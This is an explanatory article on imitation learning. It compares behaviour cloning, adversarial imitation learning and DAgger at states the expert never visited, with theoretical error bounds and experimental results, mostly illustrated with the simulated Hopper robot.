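# Adversarial imitation learning and behaviour cloning at states the expert never visited

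## Learning from demonstrations, and three kinds of unvisited state

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained program. Imitation learning suits tasks that people can describe in words but struggle to turn into a numerical score. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) traces this motive back to the early work on the subject.

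The expert's records are never complete, so a trained program will eventually meet a situation they do not contain. Behaviour cloning (BC), one standard method, copies the recorded actions by supervised learning. Adversarial imitation learning (AIL), another, lets the learner practise and trains it until the situations it visits and the actions it takes there resemble the expert's. Whether this practice improves behaviour outside the records depends a good deal on why the situation is missing from them.

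### A hopping robot

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use as a test task, is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions. It is a flat figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot, and a motor at each of its three joints. Its task is to hop forwards without falling.

At each moment the robot is in a state, which for Hopper is a list of eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, three joint angles and six velocities. An action is a choice of three torques, one per joint. The transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after an action. For Hopper, a physics simulator computes the state 0.008 seconds later. Each step also brings a reward, which for Hopper is one point for staying upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions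 in one episode, which is 1,000 by default, or eight simulated seconds. The episode stops early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about eleven degrees) in either direction, and the robot gets no reward for the remaining steps.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward over an episode. Starting positions vary slightly and policies may be random, so researchers compare policies by expected return. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

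A policy's state-action distribution is how often the policy, run in the environment, visits each pair of state and action. This frequency is the product of how often the policy reaches the state, which depends on every earlier action in the episode, and how likely it is to choose the action there. Reward attaches to pairs of state and action, so the expected return is the sum of each pair's reward weighted by its frequency. Two policies with the same state-action distribution therefore have the same expected return under any reward, including one that the learner never sees.

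### What each method may use

BC is the same procedure that trains a program to label photographs. Its training set is N recorded expert episodes, cut up into pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it. BC looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_h(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

where $s_h^i$ and $a_h^i$ are the state and the expert's action at step h of demonstration i. For continuous actions such as torques, Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, replaces the likelihood with the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded action. Either way, the objective has no term for where an action leads, and the robot need not take a single hop during training. Two policies that agree at every recorded state get identical scores, whatever they do elsewhere.

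AIL runs the learner's policy in the environment and tries to bring its state-action distribution close to the expert's:

$$\min_{\pi} D\big(d^{\pi}, \hat{d}^{E}\big)$$

Here $d^{\pi}$ is the learner's distribution, $\hat{d}^{E}$ is an estimate of the expert's from the demonstrations, and D measures the discrepancy between the two. In practice a second model, the discriminator, scores how expert-like each pair looks, and that score replaces the missing reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced GAIL, the basis for a large family of later methods. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe AIL as a contest in which one step finds the reward under which the expert most outscores the learner, and the next improves the learner under that reward. The estimate is the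 weak point because, with few demonstrations, most pairs have a count of zero. Ho and Ermon point out that an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting those pairs, purely for lack of data, so their method penalises the mismatch smoothly instead.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) adds expert queries, in which the expert says what action it would take in a state the learner has reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start with a policy cloned from expert episodes. They run it, have the expert label every state it visits, add those labels to the data, retrain on all the data, and repeat. In the early rounds the expert may control a share of the steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states. They tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space.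 Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were very similar and did not teach recovery. After 15 rounds, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off the track.

The table sets these three methods beside ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from the reward itself.

| Method | Recorded demonstrations | Acts in the environment | Expert queries | Sees the true reward |
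|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIL | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DAgger | Yes, in the first round | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A comparison of BC with AIL is thus uneven, because AIL has reward-free interaction with the environment. It can try thousands of actions the expert never took and observe how the robot's body responds, and BC has none of that information. When AIL does better, some of the gain may come from this access rather than from adversarial training. Interaction can be separated from adversarial training. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proposes a family of methods that use a simulator and a fixed set of demonstrations to correct the supervised loss for the states the learner visits. "Reward-free" also needs a small qualification for Hopper, because the episode stops when the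 robot falls, and a learner can observe the stop even without seeing the reward.

Both kinds of access are demanding. Ho and Ermon report that GAIL needed about as much interaction as training their expert from the true reward did. Santana notes that this much trial and error can be risky on a physical robot. DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings because a person has to supply quick corrections without being in control of the machine.

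### Three ways for a state to be missing

Suppose the robot's designers have a single demonstration, which began with the torso tilted very slightly forward. Hopper's starting positions vary randomly by up to 0.005 in each coordinate, so another episode might begin with the torso tilted slightly backward. The expert would then make a slightly different first hop. The states in that hop are undemonstrated, meaning that the expert's policy can reach them but the given demonstrations don't include them.

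Taken literally, this covers nearly every state, because a list of eleven real numbers almost never repeats exactly. For a robot like Hopper, it is more useful to call a state unvisited when no demonstrated state is close enough for the trained model to infer the right action from it. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming a finite list of states (the "tabular" setting), where each state is either in the data or not.

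Now suppose the learner pushes off too hard and lands with its torso leaning by 0.15 radians. It has not fallen, but the expert never leans that far. This is an off-course state, one that the expert's policy never reaches but a learner can reach by making mistakes. Ross and colleagues found a clear case in Super Mario Bros. Their expert always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often ended up pressed against one and stayed there because it had no example of how to get loose. Compounding error happens in off-course states. It is loss that grows along an episode because one mistake leads to states where further mistakes are more likely.

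The third case is a changed environment, in which the starting points, layout or dynamics at test time differ from those in training. In Hopper, a tester can easily arrange this by raising the starting disturbance well above 0.005 or loading a body model with a heavier torso. A heavier torso produces unfamiliar states, and the torques needed at the same eleven numbers may also change, so an action can be wrong even at a state that the demonstrations contain. An expert that is a fixed controller tuned to the old body might also fall over with the new one, and then it is unclear what the learner should be compared with.

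These categories depend on the expert. If a human operator sometimes stumbles and recovers, some leaning states are part of the expert's behaviour, and they count as undemonstrated, not off-course, if the recordings happen to omit the stumbles. More demonstrations will gradually cover undemonstrated states, but by definition they cannot reach off-course states, which is why extra laps did nothing for the racing game. In a changed environment, more demonstrations help only if someone records them under the new conditions, or under conditions varied enough to include something similar.

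AIL's early policies make mistakes, so the learner spends part of its training in off-course states and can learn what follows from them. It gets no such experience of a body or layout that appears only at test time. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that adversarial methods can follow the demonstrations too closely, forcing a trajectory that does not suit the learner's current state.

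Theoretical results need the same care. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a class of problems modelled on robots like Hopper, in which a wrong action leads to a bad state that no later action can escape. We can learn a lot about undemonstrated states from a theorem about such problems, but not whether a learner recovers from mistakes, because recovery is impossible in this setting.

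Spencer and colleagues draw a closely related distinction between states the expert visits with small probability and states it never visits. They assume unlimited demonstrations but not realisability, which would require the learner's policy class to contain the expert's policy. If the expert visits every state the learner will visit, even rarely, they argue that demonstrations and a simulator are enough to stop errors from compounding. If the expert never visits some of those states, they see effectively no way to recover without expert queries. This second claim seems too strong for AIL. Without a query, the learner cannot know what the expert would do while leaning at 0.15 radians, but with enough practice it might still find a way back to normal hopping.

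### The same action or the same return

That possibility separates two goals that are often both called "imitation": taking the action the expert would have taken, and earning the same return as the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, observe that some tasks require the expert's precise trajectory, while in others a similar result by another path is enough. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, sort methods by these two goals. BC and DAgger train the learner to choose the expert's actions, which should then produce the expert's return. Methods that use a learned reward or value function, a group in which they include GAIL, aim only to match the return, and a learner can do that without visiting the same states as the expert.

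Hopper's reward has no term for style, so a robot that takes short, quick hops can earn as much as an expert that takes long ones, even though almost all of its torques differ from the expert's.

The opposite failure, good agreement with a poor return, is more troublesome. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table-top ball game, contains an example. As the demonstrations grew from 80,000 time steps to 5 million, BC steadily improved at predicting the expert's actions in held-out expert states, with the share of variation it explained rising from 0.44 to 0.67. But its results in play stayed flat, at roughly 0.015 goals per episode below the expert. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes more generally that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is running, because success also depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy reaches.

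The two goals can conflict away from the demonstrations. At an undemonstrated state, the expert's action is a sensible target because the expert does go there and its return reflects what it does. At an off-course state, the expert's action may be a poor target. A neural network trained to hop, for example, will still output torques for a badly leaning robot, but nothing guarantees that those torques are any good. A learner that copied them could do worse than one that found its own way back. A skilled human expert would probably choose better actions at such states, and DAgger relies on this.

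AIL's objective does not fit neatly under either goal. Perfectly matching the expert's state-action distribution gives the learner the expert's return, by the definition of return. It also gives the learner the expert's actions, but only at states the expert visits. Ho and Ermon use a standard result that a policy can be recovered from its distribution by dividing the frequency of each state-action pair by the frequency of the state. At a state that never occurs, this is zero divided by zero, so perfect matching leaves the learner's behaviour at off-course states unspecified. This does no harm in the training environment, because a learner that matches perfectly never reaches those states, but a shove or a heavier torso could put it there.

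## What behaviour cloning does away from the demonstrations

### How the gaps get filled

In a tabular task, the policy can be a table with one row for each state at each step. BC copies the expert's action into every row the demonstrations cover and leaves the others empty. Rajaraman and colleagues define the set of BC policies as every policy that agrees with the filled rows, whatever it does in the empty ones. With four actions and 50 empty rows, there are 4⁵⁰ such policies, about 10³⁰. Some match the expert's return, and others fail at the first unfamiliar state. BC has no rule for choosing among them, so a programmer who fills the empty rows at random is making a choice that the data don't determine.

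A neural network trained to reproduce the recorded actions also outputs an action at every other state. That action depends on how the network interpolates, which in turn depends on details that have little to do with the expert. Park and Levine (2026) isolated one of these details in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They built OCBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted demonstrator that mimics human operators by following narrow, smooth paths, sticking to a plan over time, varying its grasps, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. The simulator can produce up to 200,000 steps a second, enough to supply fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data cannot explain a failure.

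Park and Levine trained policies on a two-block task and a one-disk version of the Tower of Hanoi, using four versions of the same inputs that differed only in scale. One version multiplied the position coordinates by 10, and another multiplied them by 0.1. Training and validation errors were almost the same across the four versions, but success at the task differed substantially.

To see where the policies differed in the Hanoi task, the scripted demonstrator drew up a new plan at every state a policy reached, and its action was compared with the policy's. This error differed between the versions and tracked success better than the error on held-out demonstrations did. It is a rough measure, since a state often has several good actions. But because the supply of demonstrations was endless, most of the states responsible for the difference between versions were probably off-course ones, where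 the network had to extrapolate.

### One mistake in a thousand

Supervised learning normally assumes that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. This assumption can fail in behaviour cloning because the policy's actions affect which states it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that behaviour cloning's loss can therefore grow with the square of the horizon.

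The argument is short. Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $e_h$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a state that the expert reaches at step h, and let ε be the average of $e_h$ over the episode. Until the first disagreement, the learner is exactly where the expert would be and loses nothing. If the first disagreement comes at step h, the learner can lose at most the rewards of the remaining H − h + 1 steps. The first disagreement comes at step h with probability at most $e_h$, so

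$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H-h+1)\, e_h \;\le\; H \sum_{h=1}^{H} e_h \;=\; \varepsilon H^2$$

where J is the expected return. One factor of H counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil. The loss also cannot exceed H, the whole episode's reward, so the bound is the smaller of H and εH².

Suppose a Hopper-like robot earns one point per step, errs with probability 0.001 at each step, and never recovers. Its chance of still being on course after step h is 0.999^h, so over 1,000 steps its expected loss is

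$$1000 - \sum_{h=1}^{1000} 0.999^{h} \approx 368$$

If the robot instead recovers within one step, each mistake loses it one point, and the expected loss is about one point. If it needs 50 steps to recover, the expected loss is a little under 50.

| Chance of a mistake per step | Horizon | Expected loss, no recovery | Expected loss, recovery in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
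| 0.001 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 2,000 | 19.9 | 0.02 |

The loss grows quadratically in the last two rows, where doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it. In the second row, mistakes are common enough that the loss is already levelling off towards the maximum, and the bound of 1,000 gives no information.

The recoverability parameter μ is the usual measure of how forgiving a task is. It is the largest loss of expected return that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes every later action. μ is about 1 if the expert could repair any mistake at once, and close to the horizon H if a mistake is final. In their analysis of DAgger, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell obtained a bound of μεH, where ε is the error rate in the states that the learner visits. This bound is linear in the horizon when μ is small. DAgger can measure and reduce ε because the expert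 labels those states, but BC only controls the error rate in the expert's states.

BC can therefore have a high loss even when mistakes are easy to correct. If every mistake leads to the same off-course state, and the expert's action there returns the robot to its path immediately, then μ is about 1. But the demonstrations never include that state, so the BC policy's action there is arbitrary. If that action keeps the robot in that state, the expected loss is 368, the same as when recovery is impossible.

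### How many demonstrations a table needs

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how large it will be when a tabular learner has N demonstrations. If the expert is deterministic, a BC policy can disagree with it only in rows that no demonstration reached. Consider a state that the expert occupies at a given step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so its expected contribution to the error rate is at most p(1 − p)^N. This is small for common states, which the demonstrations rarely miss, and also for very rare ones, which hardly matter. The worst case is a state that turns up about once in N episodes, and even that contributes less than 0.37/N. Adding up all |S| states gives an error rate of order |S|/N, and the quadratic argument turns this into an imitation gap of order

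$$\min\left(H, \; \frac{|S|\,H^2}{N}\right)$$

This bound holds however the programmer fills the empty rows. With 100 states and a horizon of 100, about 37,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a gap of at most 10 points out of 100. A horizon of 200 would need four times as many for the same 10-point gap. Nearly the same bound holds for an expert that randomises, with an extra factor of log N, if the learner reproduces the recorded frequency of each action.

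Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method restricted to the demonstrations can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses a problem with many rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1), one common state and one bad state. After the expert's action, the next state is a new random draw. Any other action sends the learner to the bad state, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. Each rare state has more than a one-in-three chance of being absent from the data at a given step. When the learner meets such a state, it can only guess, because the data contain no information about the right action there. At each step, the chance that a wrong guess sends the learner to the bad state is therefore of order |S|/N.

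The lower bound also covers learners that can query the expert during N episodes of practice. Once a learner enters the bad state, it can learn nothing more about the other states in that episode. It therefore does best to follow the expert throughout, which only produces ordinary demonstrations, so DAgger cannot beat BC on this problem.

An older example from Ross and Bagnell is weaker than it may appear. Their policy errs at rate ε and loses on the order of εH², but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that BC would learn the task perfectly from a single demonstration. The newer construction shows that a shortage of data alone can force the quadratic loss, but it requires both undemonstrated states that cause the mistakes and an off-course state that no policy can leave.

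### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) replied that BC often does much better than this. They treat a whole episode as one example instead of counting errors step by step, as in the quadratic argument. A simplified version for a deterministic expert shows how their analysis works.

Let the learner choose from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, and assume realisability, so that the expert's policy is in the set. BC with logarithmic loss, the objective given earlier, puts an infinite penalty on any policy that gives a recorded action zero probability. It therefore selects a policy that agrees with the expert at every step of every demonstration. Now consider a bad candidate, one that would disagree with the expert somewhere in more than a fraction q of the expert's episodes. It survives N independent demonstrations with probability at most (1 − q)^N, which is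 below e^(−qN). There are at most |Π| such candidates, so with probability at least 1 − δ none of them survives if q = log(|Π|/δ)/N. The selected policy then reproduces the expert's entire episode except with probability q. If R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, then

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{R \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

The horizon H does not appear explicitly. With dense rewards of up to one point per step, R equals H and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. If the total reward is normalised to lie between 0 and 1, as in a task that the learner either completes or fails, the gap no longer grows with the horizon. The full theorems extend this to policies that randomise and to infinite policy classes, such as neural networks, by measuring the distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole episodes.

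The result does not contradict the tabular lower bound, because log |Π| can still depend on H. A table with a separate row for each state at each step can be filled in |A|^(|S|H) ways, where |A| is the number of actions. Then log |Π| is |S|H log |A|, which brings back the second factor of H. If the learner uses the same row for a state at every step, as a network that shares its parameters across time steps does, log |Π| is only |S| log |A|.

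In the hard problem above, each episode contains H random draws of the state, so N demonstrations contain NH draws. If the learner may assume the expert acts the same way at every step, it can pool all of them, and its error rate falls from order |S|/N to order |S|/(NH). Substituting this rate into the quadratic bound gives a gap of order |S|H/N, which is linear in the horizon. The lower bound applies to experts whose choice in a state can change arbitrarily from one step to the next, and few robot controllers behave like that.

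Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert cannot improve on this rate without further assumptions about the policy class, even in tasks where a single mistake does little harm. In their tests on a simulated two-legged walker and on Atari games, the gap did not grow with the horizon.

The guarantee depends heavily on realisability. If no policy in the class reproduces the expert exactly, some disagreement remains however many demonstrations there are, and on a long task nearly every episode may contain one. The guarantee also works only by making departures from the expert's path rare, and it allows for losing everything after the first disagreement. It therefore covers undemonstrated states, through the policy class, but not how the learner behaves once it is off course.

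### Continuous actions

Counting how often the learner disagrees with the expert works for a game with a few buttons, but not for continuous actions such as torques, where a learner that outputs 0.3126 when the expert would output 0.3127 has disagreed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the problem of estimating a function on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope never above one, from N exact samples. The error shrinks like 1/N, but in the worst case the estimate is exactly right at a new point with probability zero. The disagreement rate ε is then 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The log-loss guarantee also fails, because with a deterministic expert it too relies on exact agreement.

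It seems natural to measure instead how far the learner's action is from the expert's. This works if a slightly wrong action has only slightly worse consequences, given how the learner behaves afterwards. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the consequences can grow exponentially even in systems that look very forgiving. Their condition for a forgiving system is exponential incremental stability: for constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, any two runs of the system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′, satisfy

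$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

In words, the effect of any disturbance fades by a constant factor per step. Their main theorem requires the following:

- The expert and the transition rule are deterministic and smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, and the learner does not know the transition rule.
- The system is exponentially stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it.
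- The learner has only demonstrations, and it returns a "simple" policy. Such a policy depends on the current state alone, its average action has slope at most L and curvature at most M, and any random noise has the same distribution in every state.

Under these conditions there are families of tasks where a learner can bring its action error on the expert's states down to order $\epsilon_N = N^{-s/k}$, for chosen integers s and k that set how hard the expert's policy is to estimate. Yet whatever algorithm produces the simple policy, on some task in the family its imitation gap is at least a constant times

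$$\min\left(1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_N,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right)$$

The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. Growth stops only at the cap, which depends on how smooth the policy is.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. One setting of their parameters makes the arithmetic easy. Let the state be two numbers, x and y, and let the learner control two inputs, u and v:

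$$\text{System A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

The prime marks the next value. Both systems settle to zero without control input. In the demonstrations x is always zero, and the expert plays u = −0.6y and v = 0 in either system, which keeps x at zero. If a learner copies this rule with a smooth policy, the only remaining choice that affects the growth of x near zero is how strongly u responds to x. If the learner adds a term ax to u, the next value of x is (1.4 + a)x in system A and (−0.9 + a)x in system B. The expert uses a = −1.4 in A and a = 0.9 in B, which cancels x completely in each case. The learner has no information about which system it is controlling. Its best compromise, a = −0.25, multiplies the size of x by 1.15 at every step in both systems, so a displacement of one thousandth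 grows to about one after 50 steps.

Leaving the system alone would be safe, but it would not imitate the expert. Copying the expert at states where x is zero removes the link between y and x that made system A settle by itself. In the full construction, some episodes start in a separate region where the expert's action follows a curve that finite data cannot determine exactly, and the learner's small error there pushes x away from zero.

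The displaced states near zero are off-course in this report's terms. More demonstrations make the initial displacement smaller but never show which correction is right. Pushing the system once and watching x would show this. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew the transition rule could avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system. Their bound covers the objective behind GAIL if the learner optimises it from demonstrations alone, but not GAIL as normally run, with practice in the environment. They leave the benefits and limits of such practice as an open question.

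Three further theorems vary the conditions:

| System when left alone | Learner's policy | Demonstrations | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Simple | Narrow | At least of order min(1.05^H ε_N, 1/(ML²)) |
| Stable | Smooth on average, noise may vary with the state | Narrow | At least of order min(1.05^H ε_N, ε_N^(1−c)), with 0 < c < 1 |
| Possibly unstable | Any, including policies with memory | Narrow | At least of order min(2^H ε_N, 1) |
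| Possibly unstable | Smooth and deterministic | Well spread | At most proportional to H times the action error, plus a small term |

The result in the second row uses a measure of cost that gives extra weight to rare, large failures. The result in the third row needs the state to have enough dimensions, a number that grows with the logarithm of H. In the fourth row, ordinary BC avoids exponential growth because the expert has in effect demonstrated the states that small errors lead to. This requires the expert's states to be "well spread", meaning that at each step after the first they have a smoothly varying probability density over a region, with little probability near its edge. Random noise in the expert's actions can produce such data if the actions can push the state in every direction. The expert must also stabilise the system, and the learner's action error must already be small.

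Simchowitz and colleagues found that, on their stable but difficult system, BC performed worse in use as training went on, even though its validation error kept falling. Over long runs, random actions did better than any of the learned policies that choose one action at a time. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, did better than plain BC, and action chunking helped further. A chunking policy chooses several actions at once and executes them without observing the state in between, so its errors cannot feed back into its choices during a chunk, and a stable system has time to settle.

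These are worst-case results about specially built families of tasks. They rule out a general guarantee for continuous control based only on a small imitation error on the expert's states, but they do not show that BC fails exponentially on typical robots. Hopper does not meet the conditions of the main theorem, because its foot strikes the ground abruptly and the robot falls over if left alone. The gap did not grow on the walker that Foster and colleagues tested, which also has continuous actions.

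### Failure with unlimited data

Chunking also matters on more ordinary tasks. Park and Levine compared two ways of running a BC policy on two OCBench tasks, placing one block at a fixed position and moving one disk in the Tower of Hanoi. A closed-loop policy observes the state and picks an action at every step, 50 times a second. A chunking policy picks 25 actions and executes them all before observing the state again, so it observes the state only twice a second. Both policies trained on a continuous stream of fresh demonstrations. The closed-loop policies almost completely failed, while the chunking policies worked.

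One explanation is compounding error, since a closed-loop policy makes 25 times as many decisions as a chunking policy and each can introduce a new error. To test this, Park and Levine trained a policy that acts at every step but receives the state after a random delay of zero to nine steps. It makes as many decisions as the closed-loop policy and uses older information, but it still performed well on the block task, though not as well as chunking. The number of decisions therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

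The demonstrator's memory may also matter. Like a person, the scripted demonstrator follows a plan that cannot be fully inferred from the current state. When Park and Levine made it replan at every step, the difference between closed-loop and chunking policies shrank but did not disappear. They conclude that both causes may contribute.

The demonstrator's memory should not by itself make behaviour cloning fail, however. By the result that Ho and Ermon use, a policy that exactly reproduced how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state would have the same state-action distribution, even without the demonstrator's plan. If memory does harm, it presumably does so in combination with small errors, for instance by making the policy switch between plans until it drifts to a state that no plan covers. The failures do not contradict Foster and colleagues either. A closed-loop policy cannot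 reproduce the distribution of whole episodes from a demonstrator with hidden plans, so realisability does not hold.

Policies that also saw the previous 24 states fit the demonstrations better but performed worse at the task, which suggests that missing memory was not the problem. Such a policy may learn to repeat its last action, because in smooth demonstrations that action predicts the next one very well. It may also make mistakes more easily, because a history can be unfamiliar in more ways than a single state can. Park and Levine do not determine which explanation is correct.

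Their results on overfitting are stranger. With a fixed set of 10,000 or 30,000 demonstrations, depending on the task, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell and then rose, the usual sign that a model is memorising its data. Success did not generally fall, and by the end of training it was substantially higher than when that error was lowest. In a second experiment, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations outperformed policies trained on 50,000 for one task and 30,000 for another. The difference was small but statistically significant, and the smaller and larger sets came from the same distribution.

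Park and Levine considered three explanations:

- The validation loss may be the wrong measure. The squared error between generated and recorded actions did track success better, but it levelled off while success kept rising, and it did not fully account for the advantage of the smaller dataset.
- The network may be too small for the larger dataset. Networks four times the size, with 540 million parameters, showed the same reversal.
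- Memorising may keep the policy on course. A policy that has memorised its data can follow the closest recorded path, which holds together from start to finish, where one that averages over many paths may drift between them.

The last explanation is the most interesting for undemonstrated states, because it implies that copying a nearby demonstration closely can be safer than blending several. Park and Levine support it only indirectly, through the experiment with rescaled inputs, and they cannot definitively explain why more data should ever hurt. Most of their comparisons rest on two training runs, and the demonstrator is a script, although its movements look human.

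Chunking also helps only in some systems. OCBench's actions are small changes in the arm's joint positions, and the arm mostly stays where it is without new commands. Hopper does not stay still, and a 25-step chunk would run for a fifth of a second without a new observation. The theorem for possibly unstable systems covers policies with memory, including those that use chunking, so longer chunks cannot in general replace knowing how the system responds off course.

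## How adversarial training gives a signal where there is no demonstration

Practice shows an adversarial learner where its actions lead from states off the expert's path. But practice alone does not show which outcomes are good, and the demonstrations do not cover those states. Following GAIL through one round shows where the training signal at such a state comes from.

### One round of GAIL

Ho and Ermon's algorithm starts with an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, then repeats four steps:

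1. Run the current policy for several episodes and record every pair of state and action.
2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and train the discriminator to predict the label.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs a reward that rises with the discriminator's output.
4. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on these rewards.

From here on, D(s, a) stands for the discriminator's output, which estimates the probability that a pair came from the expert. It is high for expert-like pairs. Ho and Ermon used the opposite sign, but Santana notes that most modern implementations use this one, as do recent papers such as *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026). The objective is then

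$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d^{E}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big]$$

Step 2 raises this expression, and step 4 lowers it using the reward −log(1 − D). Ho and Ermon also limit how far the policy can move in one round, because estimates from a few episodes are noisy.

The best possible discriminator has a simple form. Take a single pair that makes up a share p of the expert's data and a share q of the learner's. It contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the objective, which is largest when D = p/(p + q). Hence

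$$D^{*}(s,a) = \frac{\hat d^{E}(s,a)}{\hat d^{E}(s,a)+d^{\pi}(s,a)}, \qquad r(s,a) = \log\left(1+\frac{\hat d^{E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}\right)$$

A pair that the expert visits three times as often as the learner gets D = 0.75 and a reward of about 1.39. The reward falls as the learner visits the pair more often. Other rewards built from the same ratio correspond to other discrepancy measures, which a later section compares.

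### The score at an unseen state

Suppose the discriminator can give every state-action pair its own score, as a table could. At an undemonstrated state, the expert's estimated frequency is zero for every action. If the learner visits the state, the formula gives D = 0 and a reward of 0, whatever the learner does. Hopper's slightly backward start, from which the expert would hop away normally, gets the same score as the 0.15-radian lean that the expert never shows. Even the expert's own action at the backward start would count as non-expert. The reward at the state itself therefore contains no information about what the expert would do there.

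Reinforcement learning judges an action by its value, not just by its immediate reward. The value is the total reward expected from that point on, with a reward k steps later multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

Take a snapshot of training in which every demonstrated pair earns 1, every other pair earns 0, and γ is 0.9. To keep the sums short, let the episode run for ever. A learner that stays on the demonstrated path collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. Now put it two steps off the path. If it heads straight back, it earns nothing for two steps and then 10, discounted twice:

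$$0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$$

If it wastes one step first, the total is about 7.3, and if it never returns, the total is 0. The values rank the actions even though all have the same immediate reward. The learner can also discover a long route one step at a time. Once it has found its way back from a state one step away, that state has a value of 9, which makes it worth reaching from two steps away.

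In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) say that adversarial methods give the learner an incentive to copy the expert's actions in demonstrated states and an incentive to return to those states after leaving them. Behaviour cloning provides only the first incentive.

Adversarial training teaches the learner to return to demonstrated states, which may not be what the expert would do. Suppose that from Hopper's backward start the expert takes a long hop that rejoins the demonstrated gait after six steps, while a shuffle rejoins it after two. The hop is worth 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.3, and the shuffle is worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1. The learner will shuffle, even if the true reward favours the hop. If the expert's route from the new start never meets the demonstrated one, following it is worth nothing. The next section covers when matching does recover the expert's own action.

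The incentive to return can also keep a learner from reaching the goal. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the snapshot's rewards, this earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A learner that keeps stepping back from state 2 to state 1 and repeating the demonstrated first move earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, and never reaches the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues found the same preference for looping under GAIL's own reward with a discount of 0.99. They fix this by treating the finished episode as a state that the discriminator also scores. In the snapshot, this raises the value of the expert's route to 10, above the loop's 5.3.

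### Imitation with a fixed reward

The snapshot can itself serve as an imitation algorithm. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) gives a reward of 1 to every state-action pair in the demonstrations and 0 to all others, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm once. It uses no discriminator, and the reward function stays fixed throughout.

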